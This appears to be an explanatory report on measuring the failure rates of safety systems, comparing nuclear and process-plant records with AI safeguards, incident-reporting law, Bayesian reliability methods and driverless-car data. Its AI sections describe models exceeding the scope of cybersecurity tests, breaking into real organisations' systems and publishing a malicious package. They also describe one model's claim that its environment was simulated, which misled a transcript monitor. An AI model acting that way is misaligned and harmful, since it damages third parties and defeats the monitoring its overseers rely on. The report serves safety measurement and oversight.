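| Failure | Average in risk assessments | Estimate from records |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 0.034% | 0.21% |
| Electric pump does not start | 0.28% | 0.081% |
| Turbine pump does not start | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Turbine pump stops running, per hour | 0.17% | 0.82% |

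By this comparison, the assessments underestimated the chance of a system failure by a factor of six, even though they overestimated the chance that an electric pump would not start. The difference came mainly from the turbine pumps and from the tanks and pipes that supply all the pumps with water.

Most assessments treated a failure of the water supply as negligible or left it out, but the records contained one such failure in 1,116 demands. Two electric pumps started, but the water pressure at their inlets was too low, so the system switched automatically to a backup supply. Clams and sludge in the backup water then clogged the control valves and greatly reduced the flow to two of the four steam generators, which extra pumps drawing the same water would not have prevented.

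At some plants, the water supply accounted for as much as 99% of the estimated failure probability. These estimates rely heavily on one event, and they are too high for plants with a good backup water source because the analysts did not include backups in their models. Still, the event revealed a way to fail that many assessments had not seriously considered.

The evidence on turbine pumps was also thin. The analysts found three failures in 371 hours of running, and they had estimated some of those hours because the reports did not give them. Most runs lasted less than two hours. Extending the pumps' failure rate to 24 hours assumes it stays constant, but the diesel generators' rate had fallen sharply after the first half hour. The true 24-hour risk may therefore be lower than the extrapolated figure.

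One plant's assessment was much harder to defend. Its turbine pump had failed once in 60 hours of running, a rate of 1.7% per hour. The analysts judged this too little evidence and used a generic rate of 0.002% per hour, over 800 times lower. At that rate, the chance of any failure in those 60 hours would have been about 0.1%. The analysts were right that one failure cannot give a precise rate, but it was good evidence against the generic one. Other plants had formally combined their own records with generic rates, and their records usually made little difference to the result.

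### Process plants

Chemical plants and refineries follow the international standard IEC 61511 for automatic safety systems. A typical safety function has a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, a controller that selects the response, and a valve or other device that makes the process safe. The risk assessment gives each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 function may fail on no more than one demand in 10, and each higher level makes the limit ten times stricter. *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (Keswick, 2019) reports that most functions in process plants need level 1 or 2.

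The standard requires operators to check whether equipment fails as rarely as the designers assumed, and to compare the number of demands on it with the number assumed in the risk assessment. Suppose a shutdown system has to act whenever the pressure gets too high, and it fails on 1 demand in 200. If the assessment assumes one demand every ten years, the plant should have an accident about once in 2,000 years. If the pressure actually gets too high once a year, the accident will happen about once in 200 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as its designers assumed.

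Demand rates are often much easier to check than failure probabilities. If the plant has three demands in its first three years, the assumed rate is almost certainly wrong, because at that rate the chance of three or more is only 0.4%. Confirming the 1 in 200 failure probability would take about 600 real demands without a failure, so the operator has to rely on regular tests and on records from similar equipment.

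The 2016 edition of the standard also requires periodic assessments of systems in operation, to ensure that operation and maintenance match the design assumptions. It does not specify how often. Keswick, a consultant who had assessed such systems for more than a decade, found that assessments after start-up were less common than those before it. They seemed especially rare for systems older than the standard that were not undergoing major changes. Poor procedures could also leave a plant with few or no records of tests and failures, which would make the required comparison impossible.

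This is one assessor's experience, mostly from projects that had not yet started up, so it cannot show how many plants comply. But it suggests that a requirement to compare figures achieves little unless someone also makes sure staff record the data.

### Digital control equipment

Digital controllers resemble AI more closely than pumps do, because their software faults come from programming, design or settings rather than wear. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) examined whether operating records could provide failure rates for this equipment.

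The researchers first searched reports sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "digital" and "software". They read the 206 candidates this produced and confirmed 43. Hardware caused 23 of these and software caused 20. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, or about 5.6% of the total for the period. They also searched a larger industry database covering 1997 to 2023 and found 636 events that probably involved digital equipment.

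These numbers show that failures happen, but not how likely they are. Neither database consistently records how many devices of each type are in use, how long they run or how often the plant needs them. If the 636 events came from 1,000 devices, the failure rate per device would be 100 times higher than if they came from 100,000.

The cause was also unknown for 88.5% of the events involving hardware and 61.2% of those involving software in the industry database. Digital failures have no agreed classification, so Liu and colleagues had to use their own judgement in borderline cases. They concluded that the records can help analysts decide which failures to include in a risk assessment, but cannot yet support routine estimates of failure rates. They recommended recording the missing information in the existing national databases.

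A count of events is also a poor guide to their importance. Radiation monitors and plant computers accounted for more than half of the 636 events, but many such systems only monitor the plant or support other equipment.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two problems that analysts might both call common-cause failure. In one, a shared fault disables several digital devices meant to back each other up. In the other, a single digital failure affects several parts of the plant or misleads its operators. They recommend drawing the second kind directly into the fault tree. This would also suit a service that uses one AI model both to filter answers and to choose which ones a human reviews. An outage of that model would disable both safeguards, and an analyst can show that in the tree without estimating a beta factor.

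### How AI compares

AI developers should find it easier than nuclear operators to collect many demands. The 72 plants took nine years to accumulate 1,117 demands on their feedwater systems, while the filter in the worked example receives about 1,000 dangerous answers a year.

Failure records are also easier to pool for AI models, because copies of one version are identical. Each pump has its own history of wear and repair, so the nuclear analysts had to check for differences between plants before pooling their records. With copies of a model, any differences in failure rates come from their users, instructions and surrounding software. But identical copies also share every weakness. A published prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably get past the others' too. That prompt could cause a thousand failures, and a good record from the week before would not have predicted them.

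AI systems also change much faster than diesel generators. Grant and colleagues found no significant trend in the generators' reliability over seven years, so it was reasonable to combine data from different years. The failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured at OpenAI shifted even while a single model was in use, and new models came out every few months. A model may be out of use before its developer has enough data to confirm a very low failure rate.

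AI developers also don't share a definition of failure, and Broadwater's results depended heavily on which definition applied. Two developers could publish the same failure rate and mean different things by it. To pool their records, developers would have to agree on what counts as a failure, what counts as a demand and which parts of the system to include, as the nuclear analysts had to do even for pumps.

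## How can the failures of AI systems in use be counted?

To work out a delivered failure rate, operators have to decide what counts as a failure, count the demands, and allow for failures that nobody noticed.

### Definitions, demands and silent failures

The choice of what to count can change a failure rate several times over. After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 122 runs of cybersecurity tests on seven AI models. It found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. That is about 16 actions per 100 runs, or about eight runs per 100 with at least one such action. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so a count of separate incidents would include only a few.

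UK AISI also published the number of runs for each of the two models responsible. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. This implies that Mythos 5 broke the limits in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. Without the run counts, readers could not tell whether Mythos 5 broke the limits in a larger share of its runs or just had more runs.

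Demands can be hard to count. The filter in the worked example is expected to face 1,000 dangerous answers a year, but its log shows only the answers it blocked. If it misses 5% of them, the log will show 950 blocks, and the operator may conclude that the model gave slightly fewer dangerous answers that year. To count all the demands on the filter, the operator also has to find the dangerous answers it missed.

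Some failures leave no sign that anything went wrong. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a failure silent if people discover it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. One system in the literature Bajaj reviews kept an accuracy of 86% to 88% through five successive checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Bajaj judged 53% of 36 public incidents to be silent. Somebody has to notice a failure before it can become a public incident, so this figure does not show that about half of all failures are silent. Bajaj also classifies every failure of the monitoring itself as silent, so part of the 53% follows from the definition. More usefully, Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known type of monitor would have caught if anyone had installed it. In several classes of failure, most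 cases were of the second kind.

### Four ways to find failures

Operators can look for failures by sampling traffic at random, setting up automatic alerts, collecting users' complaints or gathering reports of incidents.

| Method | What counts as a failure | Number of demands | Chance of noticing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Whatever the reviewers' rules say | Known | High within the sample, but rare failures seldom enter it |
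| Automatic alerts | Whatever the detector flags | Known, if the detector checks all traffic | Varies widely with the type of failure |
| User reports | Whatever users object to | Needs a separate count | Low if users do not notice or mind |
| Incident reports | Events above a legal or editorial threshold | Usually missing | Unknown, but probably higher for severe harm |

Random sampling is the most direct way to measure a failure rate, because the operator knows how many outputs the reviewers examined and how likely each was to be selected. But the estimate can be very imprecise when failures are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million messages a year and a classifier marks one million of them as risky. Reviewers read 10,000 random messages from the risky group and 10,000 from the rest. They find 20 failures in the risky sample, which implies about 2,000 a year in that group, and none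 in the second sample. By the zero-failure rule, the second sample rules out only failure rates above about 0.03%, which is about 30,000 of the remaining 99 million messages. The reviewers' data are therefore consistent with both 2,000 and 32,000 failures a year.

Automatic alerts can cover all the traffic, but their chance of catching a failure depends heavily on what the failure looks like. Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts from three of the four break-ins described earlier. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about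 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

An alert can also catch something its designers did not anticipate. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that UK AISI declared its July incident after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The institute knew from that alert where to look, and the counts then came from the review of all 122 runs.

User reports work best for failures that annoy or injure the user. In one of Bajaj's examples, an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal held the airline liable. But someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has little reason to complain. The invented service will therefore probably receive few useful complaints about its filter, however badly the filter performs.

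Incident reports often explain what went wrong in more detail than the other three. They are useful for adding a missing branch to a fault tree, but not for estimating its probability.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When failures are rare, even a good automatic grader can produce a badly wrong rate.

Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it will flag 8 of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 99,990 good outputs, so it reports about 108 failures, nearly 11 times the true number. If the true rate doubles to 20, the reported rate rises only to about 116, and the operator may mistake the increase for noise.

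An operator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards. If r is the reported rate, s the share of failures the grader catches and f the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (r − f) / (s − f).

Here that is (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is 10 per 100,000.

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it needs a very accurate value of f. If the grader flags 0.09% of good outputs instead of 0.1%, the same 108 flags imply a true rate of about 23 per 100,000. If it flags 0.11%, the formula gives a negative rate. To measure f to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check the grader's work on about 380,000 good outputs. Even if f were known exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance between samples, enough that 108 flags in a single sample of 100,000 outputs would not rule out a true rate of zero.

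It is usually better to have people read the 108 flagged outputs. They should find about eight real failures, and dividing by 0.8 gives the true rate of 10 per 100,000. This removes the false alarms without anyone having to know how common they are. Because of chance, a count of eight is still consistent with a corrected rate of about 4 to 20 per 100,000, but a larger sample would narrow the range.

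The 80% is harder to check because the two failures that the grader missed are among the 99,892 outputs it passed, and nobody will read them all. Developers can plant known failures and see how many the grader catches, though planted failures may be more obvious than real ones. They can also test the grader on real failures found in some other way.

### Using overlap to estimate what everyone missed

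Two independent ways of detecting failures can be used together to estimate how many failures neither detected. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that in one month automatic alerts find 60 real failures and users report 40, with 24 failures on both lists. The alerts caught 24 of the 40 that users reported, or 60%. If the alerts also catch 60% of all failures, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists contain 76 different failures, so about 24 are on neither list. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between about 80 and 120. If one method finds *a* failures, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

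This calculation assumes that being on one list makes a failure neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Real failures often break this assumption because some are more conspicuous than others. For example, the service might actually have had 200 failures that month, with 100 conspicuous ones that the alerts and users caught at the rates above and 100 silent ones that neither could catch. The lists would still contain 60 and 40 failures, with 24 on both, and the estimate would still be 100. The result is too optimistic because both methods miss the same failures, just as the two filters missed the same hard answers.

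The estimate can also be too high. If an alert blocks an answer before the user sees it, the user cannot report it, and the overlap between the lists shrinks regardless of how many failures there are. Analysts also have to match the two lists correctly, remove false alarms from both and check that both cover the same traffic over the same period. A failure described differently on the two lists will look like two failures and reduce the overlap.

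Methods that examine different evidence are more likely to be independent. Anthropic's after-the-event monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A classifier that judges each action before an agent carries it out would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of the actions of an internal research model involved in a second incident. The after-the-event monitor would have caught the second incident, but probably only because the research model eventually identified the harm and wrote about it.

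With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some of the links between them. They still cannot estimate how many failures were undetectable by all the methods used to compile the lists. A thorough review of randomly chosen outputs can find some of these failures if the reviewers can recognise them.

### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show that a company can confirm failures happened and still not know their rate. On July 21, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

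In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three organisations. Four runs attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. By July 30, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might never have learned of these incidents.

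After the fourth incident turned up outside the first search, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included training environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from agents that work under other agents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had picked out for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

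A useful failure rate would divide the seven runs by the number of demands, meaning runs with the conditions shared by all four incidents. In each incident, a model had instructions to break into something, an open internet connection that it had been told did not exist, and no stated limits on where to look. Anthropic has not given the number of runs with those conditions, and neither total counts only those runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about four per 100,000. Counting the fourth incident, seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower.

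The overlap method does not help much either. The first search found three incidents and the second found the same three plus one more, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which leaves none to be found. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the second search, and both searches depended on recognising signs in transcripts. The wider search is good evidence that there were few similar incidents with obvious signs, but the formula adds nothing to that evidence.

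Anthropic also changed how it classified the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and called this misalignment. A database of alignment failures might therefore have left the incidents out in July and included them in September.

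Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the UK AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

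These percentages resemble probabilities of failure on demand, but only for one unusual kind of demand. In the simulated version, an automated auditor was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so nobody can convert the percentages into a failure rate.

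### Public databases and company reports

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from news stories and other public sources. Their databases help analysts discover how systems fail, but the number of entries depends on what journalists notice and choose to report. If the number of reported chatbot failures doubles in a year, the chatbots may have become worse, attracted twice as many users, or drawn more press coverage.

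Dividing one database count by another does not solve this. In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details from incident stories collected by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Their software calculated probabilities from the stories. For facial recognition, the probability of the "unacceptable" risk level in the EU's AI Act was 33%, high enough to trigger a warning in their example.

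The 33% is the share of facial recognition stories in the collection that describe a use at that level. It is not the chance that a facial recognition system will cause harm, and it would stay the same however many more times the technology worked correctly. The published percentages for the four risk levels (33%, 17%, 17% and 33%) would fit a collection of only six stories. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that biased or insufficient news coverage could undermine the results. Their method could help someone search a large archive, but its probabilities should not be used in a fault tree.

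Companies have better records than journalists, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Such case studies show that certain kinds of misuse occur, and may justify adding a scenario to a risk assessment, but they cannot show how many operations went undetected. OpenAI published rates per 100,000 replies to check its simulated deployments. These rates are much closer to what a risk assessment needs, because they include the number of replies examined.

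### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly require companies to report AI incidents. These are the main ones that bear on developers of general-purpose models, makers of high-risk systems and operators of automated vehicles:

| Rule | Applies from | Who reports what | Are demand counts required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | August 2, 2026, but see below | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | No |
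| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | August 2, 2025 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced, report critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models report safety incidents | No |
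| US crash reporting order | June 2021, narrowed in June 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems report crashes | No |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports normally go to national authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sends some of them to the European Commission's AI Office instead, including reports on most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

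These duties probably have little practical effect yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not exempt Articles 72 and 73 from the general start date of August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025 but had not published the final version by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

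Article 72 could eventually do more to help estimate failure rates. It requires providers to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The July amendments dropped a compulsory template for this plan to give providers more flexibility. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. If the template includes the number of demands and a definition of failure, providers' records could become comparable.

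For general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and the Commission published a matching report template in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to do so. Under the code, providers should also supply relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. This evidence is valuable but still does not include the number of uses.

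California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, including, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not qualify, because the company reported the theft of credentials and data, not injuries. New York's law will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred.

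A record built from such reports will therefore contain only the most serious events, and a year with no reports will be weak evidence of how often a safeguard fails. Records may also be hard to compare across borders, because an infringement of fundamental rights can be a serious incident in the EU without being a critical safety incident in California.

The US crash reporting order has produced the longest record of the five. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes the reports but warns that they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles a company operates or the distance those vehicles travel. Some driverless-car companies publish their mileage separately, so their crash rates can be calculated.

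### Confidential reporting

Legal duties to report usually cover harm that has already happened, and people may hesitate to report their own mistakes to a regulator. People who propose confidential reporting of AI incidents often cite aviation as a model. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of unsafe events, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the accounts. The FAA generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though this protection excludes accidents and crimes.

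The system works partly because NASA does not enforce aviation rules, so people can report to it without informing the agency that could punish them. An AI version would need a similarly neutral host. In 2024, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme in which companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but a report about an unreleased model with an unusual ability might narrow its source to a team of 20 people at one laboratory. Employees would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators, since a report could reveal trade secrets or embarrass the company.

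Even a successful scheme of this kind would not produce failure rates. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and cannot show how often a problem occurs. Reports about one airport might surge because conditions there got worse, or because a safety campaign encouraged pilots to report problems.

Another aviation programme, which MITRE helps run, comes closer to providing rates. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data from routine flights, with identifying details removed, so analysts can compare, for example, the number of unstable landings with the total number of landings. AI developers could similarly give a neutral organisation their counts of conversations, tool actions and failures under shared definitions. If the organisation also tested each developer's grader on the same examples, it could publish combined rates without revealing users' conversations.

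## How much confidence does a failure-free record give?

Suppose the filter in the worked example blocks 100 dangerous answers in a row. By the zero-failure rule, a filter that misses more than about 3% of dangerous answers would rarely block all 100. But a risk assessment needs the chance that this filter misses the next dangerous answer, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

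### Prior and posterior

Bayesian inference combines earlier beliefs with new data. Before the test, the assessor lists the possible failure figures and gives each one a probability. These probabilities are the prior. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure figure would produce the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

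Suppose the filter misses either 0.1% of dangerous answers or 5%. A filter that misses 0.1% has a 90% chance of catching 100 in a row, while one that misses 5% has only a 0.6% chance. Three assessors with different priors would draw these conclusions from the same record:

| Chance of a 5% miss rate, before the test | Chance of a 5% miss rate, after the test | Chance of missing the next answer |
|---|---|---|
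| 50% | 0.65% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.37% |
| 99% | 39% | 2.0% |

Their final answers differ by a factor of 15. After 1,000 catches in a row, all three would be practically certain that the filter's miss rate is 0.1%, but only because the two candidate rates are so far apart. In reality the rate could lie anywhere between them or below both.

Assessors who start with different priors can still disagree after thousands of failure-free tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives three priors with the same average failure probability, 1 in 10,000, but different shapes. Confidence that the true figure is no higher than 1 in 10,000 starts at 60%, 63% or 83%, depending on the prior. After 10,000 demands without a failure, it would be 80%, 86% or 98%. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would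 accept the system under only one of the three priors.

### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

Few assessors could defend a full prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure probabilities. But they may be able to defend a single statement, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only statements of this kind. The assessor considers every prior consistent with those statements and takes the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

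The method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was partly a response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a stronger case for the reliability of the simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the weaker figure for the software, and extensive testing later supported it. At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

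Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning holds. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and can say nothing more about it. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this gives a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.001 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 1), or about 1.1%. In general, if *y* is the claimed limit and *x* is the doubt about it, the chance is *x* + *y* − *xy*. Here the 1% doubt contributes about ten times as much as the claimed limit. To justify using 0.001 as the chance of failure on the next demand, an assessor who claims a limit of 0.0001 would need 99.91% confidence in it.

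A short record of 50 demands without failure removes most of this pessimism. It rules out a system that always fails, so the worst prior now puts the 1% on a system that fails about 2% of the time. The chance of failure on the next demand falls from 1.1% to 0.107%.

Further testing then adds very little. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.1004%. No record can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has expressed no belief about failure probabilities lower than that. The assessor can get past this limit by defending some chance that the system has no faults. If that chance is 50%, 5,000 failure-free demands reduce the worst-case figure to about 1 in 18,000. Bishop and colleagues think experts could plausibly hold such a belief about a simple system with some formal proof of correctness. That belief would be very hard to defend for a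 language model.

An AI developer therefore needs other grounds for a starting belief. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a method for classifiers. They estimate how often a model errs on small variations of an input, then weight the results by how often such inputs occur in use (the operational profile). This could give a filter's developer a defensible starting belief, but only if the developer knows that profile fairly well.

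### Tests that are not independent

These calculations all treat the outcomes of demands as independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. If that chance equals the overall failure probability, the outcomes are independent. If it is 100%, the system either handles every demand or fails every demand, so a system with a 50% failure probability would have a 50% chance of passing a test of any length.

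In the main example, the target is a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that one failure makes another more likely, and a 5% chance that it makes another less likely. An assessor who assumed independence would approach certainty as failure-free demands accumulated. With the doubts included, the worst-case confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. Only the doubt that one failure makes another more likely has this effect.

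It seems odd that more successes could reduce confidence, but a small invented example shows how it happens. Before testing a filter, an assessor considers three possibilities:

- a 95% chance that it misses 1 dangerous answer in 100,000
- a 4% chance that it misses 1 in 100 and the test can reveal this
- a 1% chance that it misses 1 in 100 but the test is too easy to reveal any misses

After 1,000 tests without a miss, the assessor should be 98.9% confident that the filter is good. If there are still no misses, that confidence should fall to 97% after 100,000 tests and to 39% after 500,000. Even the good filter would almost certainly have missed something in 500,000 tests, so a perfect score at that point is a reason to suspect the test.

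A grader that overlooks failures would have the same effect as an easy test. Developers can check for both problems, for instance by planting known failures, and a good result would justify less doubt. The concern is realistic for AI because a large test may contain few distinct inputs. Broadwater's 9,000 responses per model came from about 90 prompts.

Salako and Zhao found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that a record with failures can sometimes give more confidence than a failure-free one. A failure followed by a success rules out the possibility that the system gives the same result every time. It also shows that the test can detect at least some failures.

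### Records that contain failures

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the conservative method to records with failures, this time assuming independent demands. In one example, an assessor wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a conventional prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one. An assessor who keeps only three probabilities from that prior and assumes the worst about everything else needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 with one.

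The assessor also has to state more beliefs than before. If the only stated belief is 99% confidence in a limit of 0.001, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, regardless of how many successes were observed. This is because the worst prior allows only a system that never fails or one that almost always fails, and the failure rules out the first.

When software is repaired after a failure, Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of successes because the software has changed. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair achieved nothing. With the conventional prior, restarting requires another 4,602 successes. Keeping the failure requires at least 4,627, and over 9,000 if the failure came near the start.

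### Driving to safety

Driverless cars have the most complete public record of use and serious failures of any AI system. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

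Later researchers tried to reduce the mileage by using other evidence. In Salako and Zhao's car example, the assessor starts with some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than the average human driver and wants to show that it is at least as safe. This belief can help, but if errors may cluster, for instance in bad weather, a long record without deaths eventually undermines confidence, as in the filter example. Each death also adds substantially to the required distance, especially if deaths come in succession.

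Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, argues against estimating a single crash probability per mile, because a car's average depends on how much it drives in difficult conditions, such as heavy traffic. Popov's method uses the whole fleet's records to estimate a crash rate for each set of conditions, and each car's own trips to estimate its mix of conditions.

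This seems a better match for how the cars work, but it requires a prior for every set of conditions. Popov had to demonstrate it on invented data because the accident databases available in the United States, Britain and Germany were not detailed enough.

### What 271 million miles establish

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now almost reached Kalra and Paddock's distance. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

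| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

These rates imply about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, and about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death instead of 58. Chance could not plausibly explain either difference.

The injury result has also been stable. An earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the current figure is 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found an 81% reduction over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than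 human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports fairly similar injury crash rates for its cars in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The institute had to make another difficult adjustment because driverless-car companies report minor bumps that human drivers usually don't. It judged that people would normally have reported only 22% of 736 such crashes to the police. Even so, only a very large error in the benchmark would eliminate an 80% reduction.

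The evidence on deaths is much weaker. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US death rate has been around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce three or four deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle.

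If that was the only death in the record, the 95% upper bound is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. Waymo would need about 430 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring the bound down to 1.1. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads and counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved.

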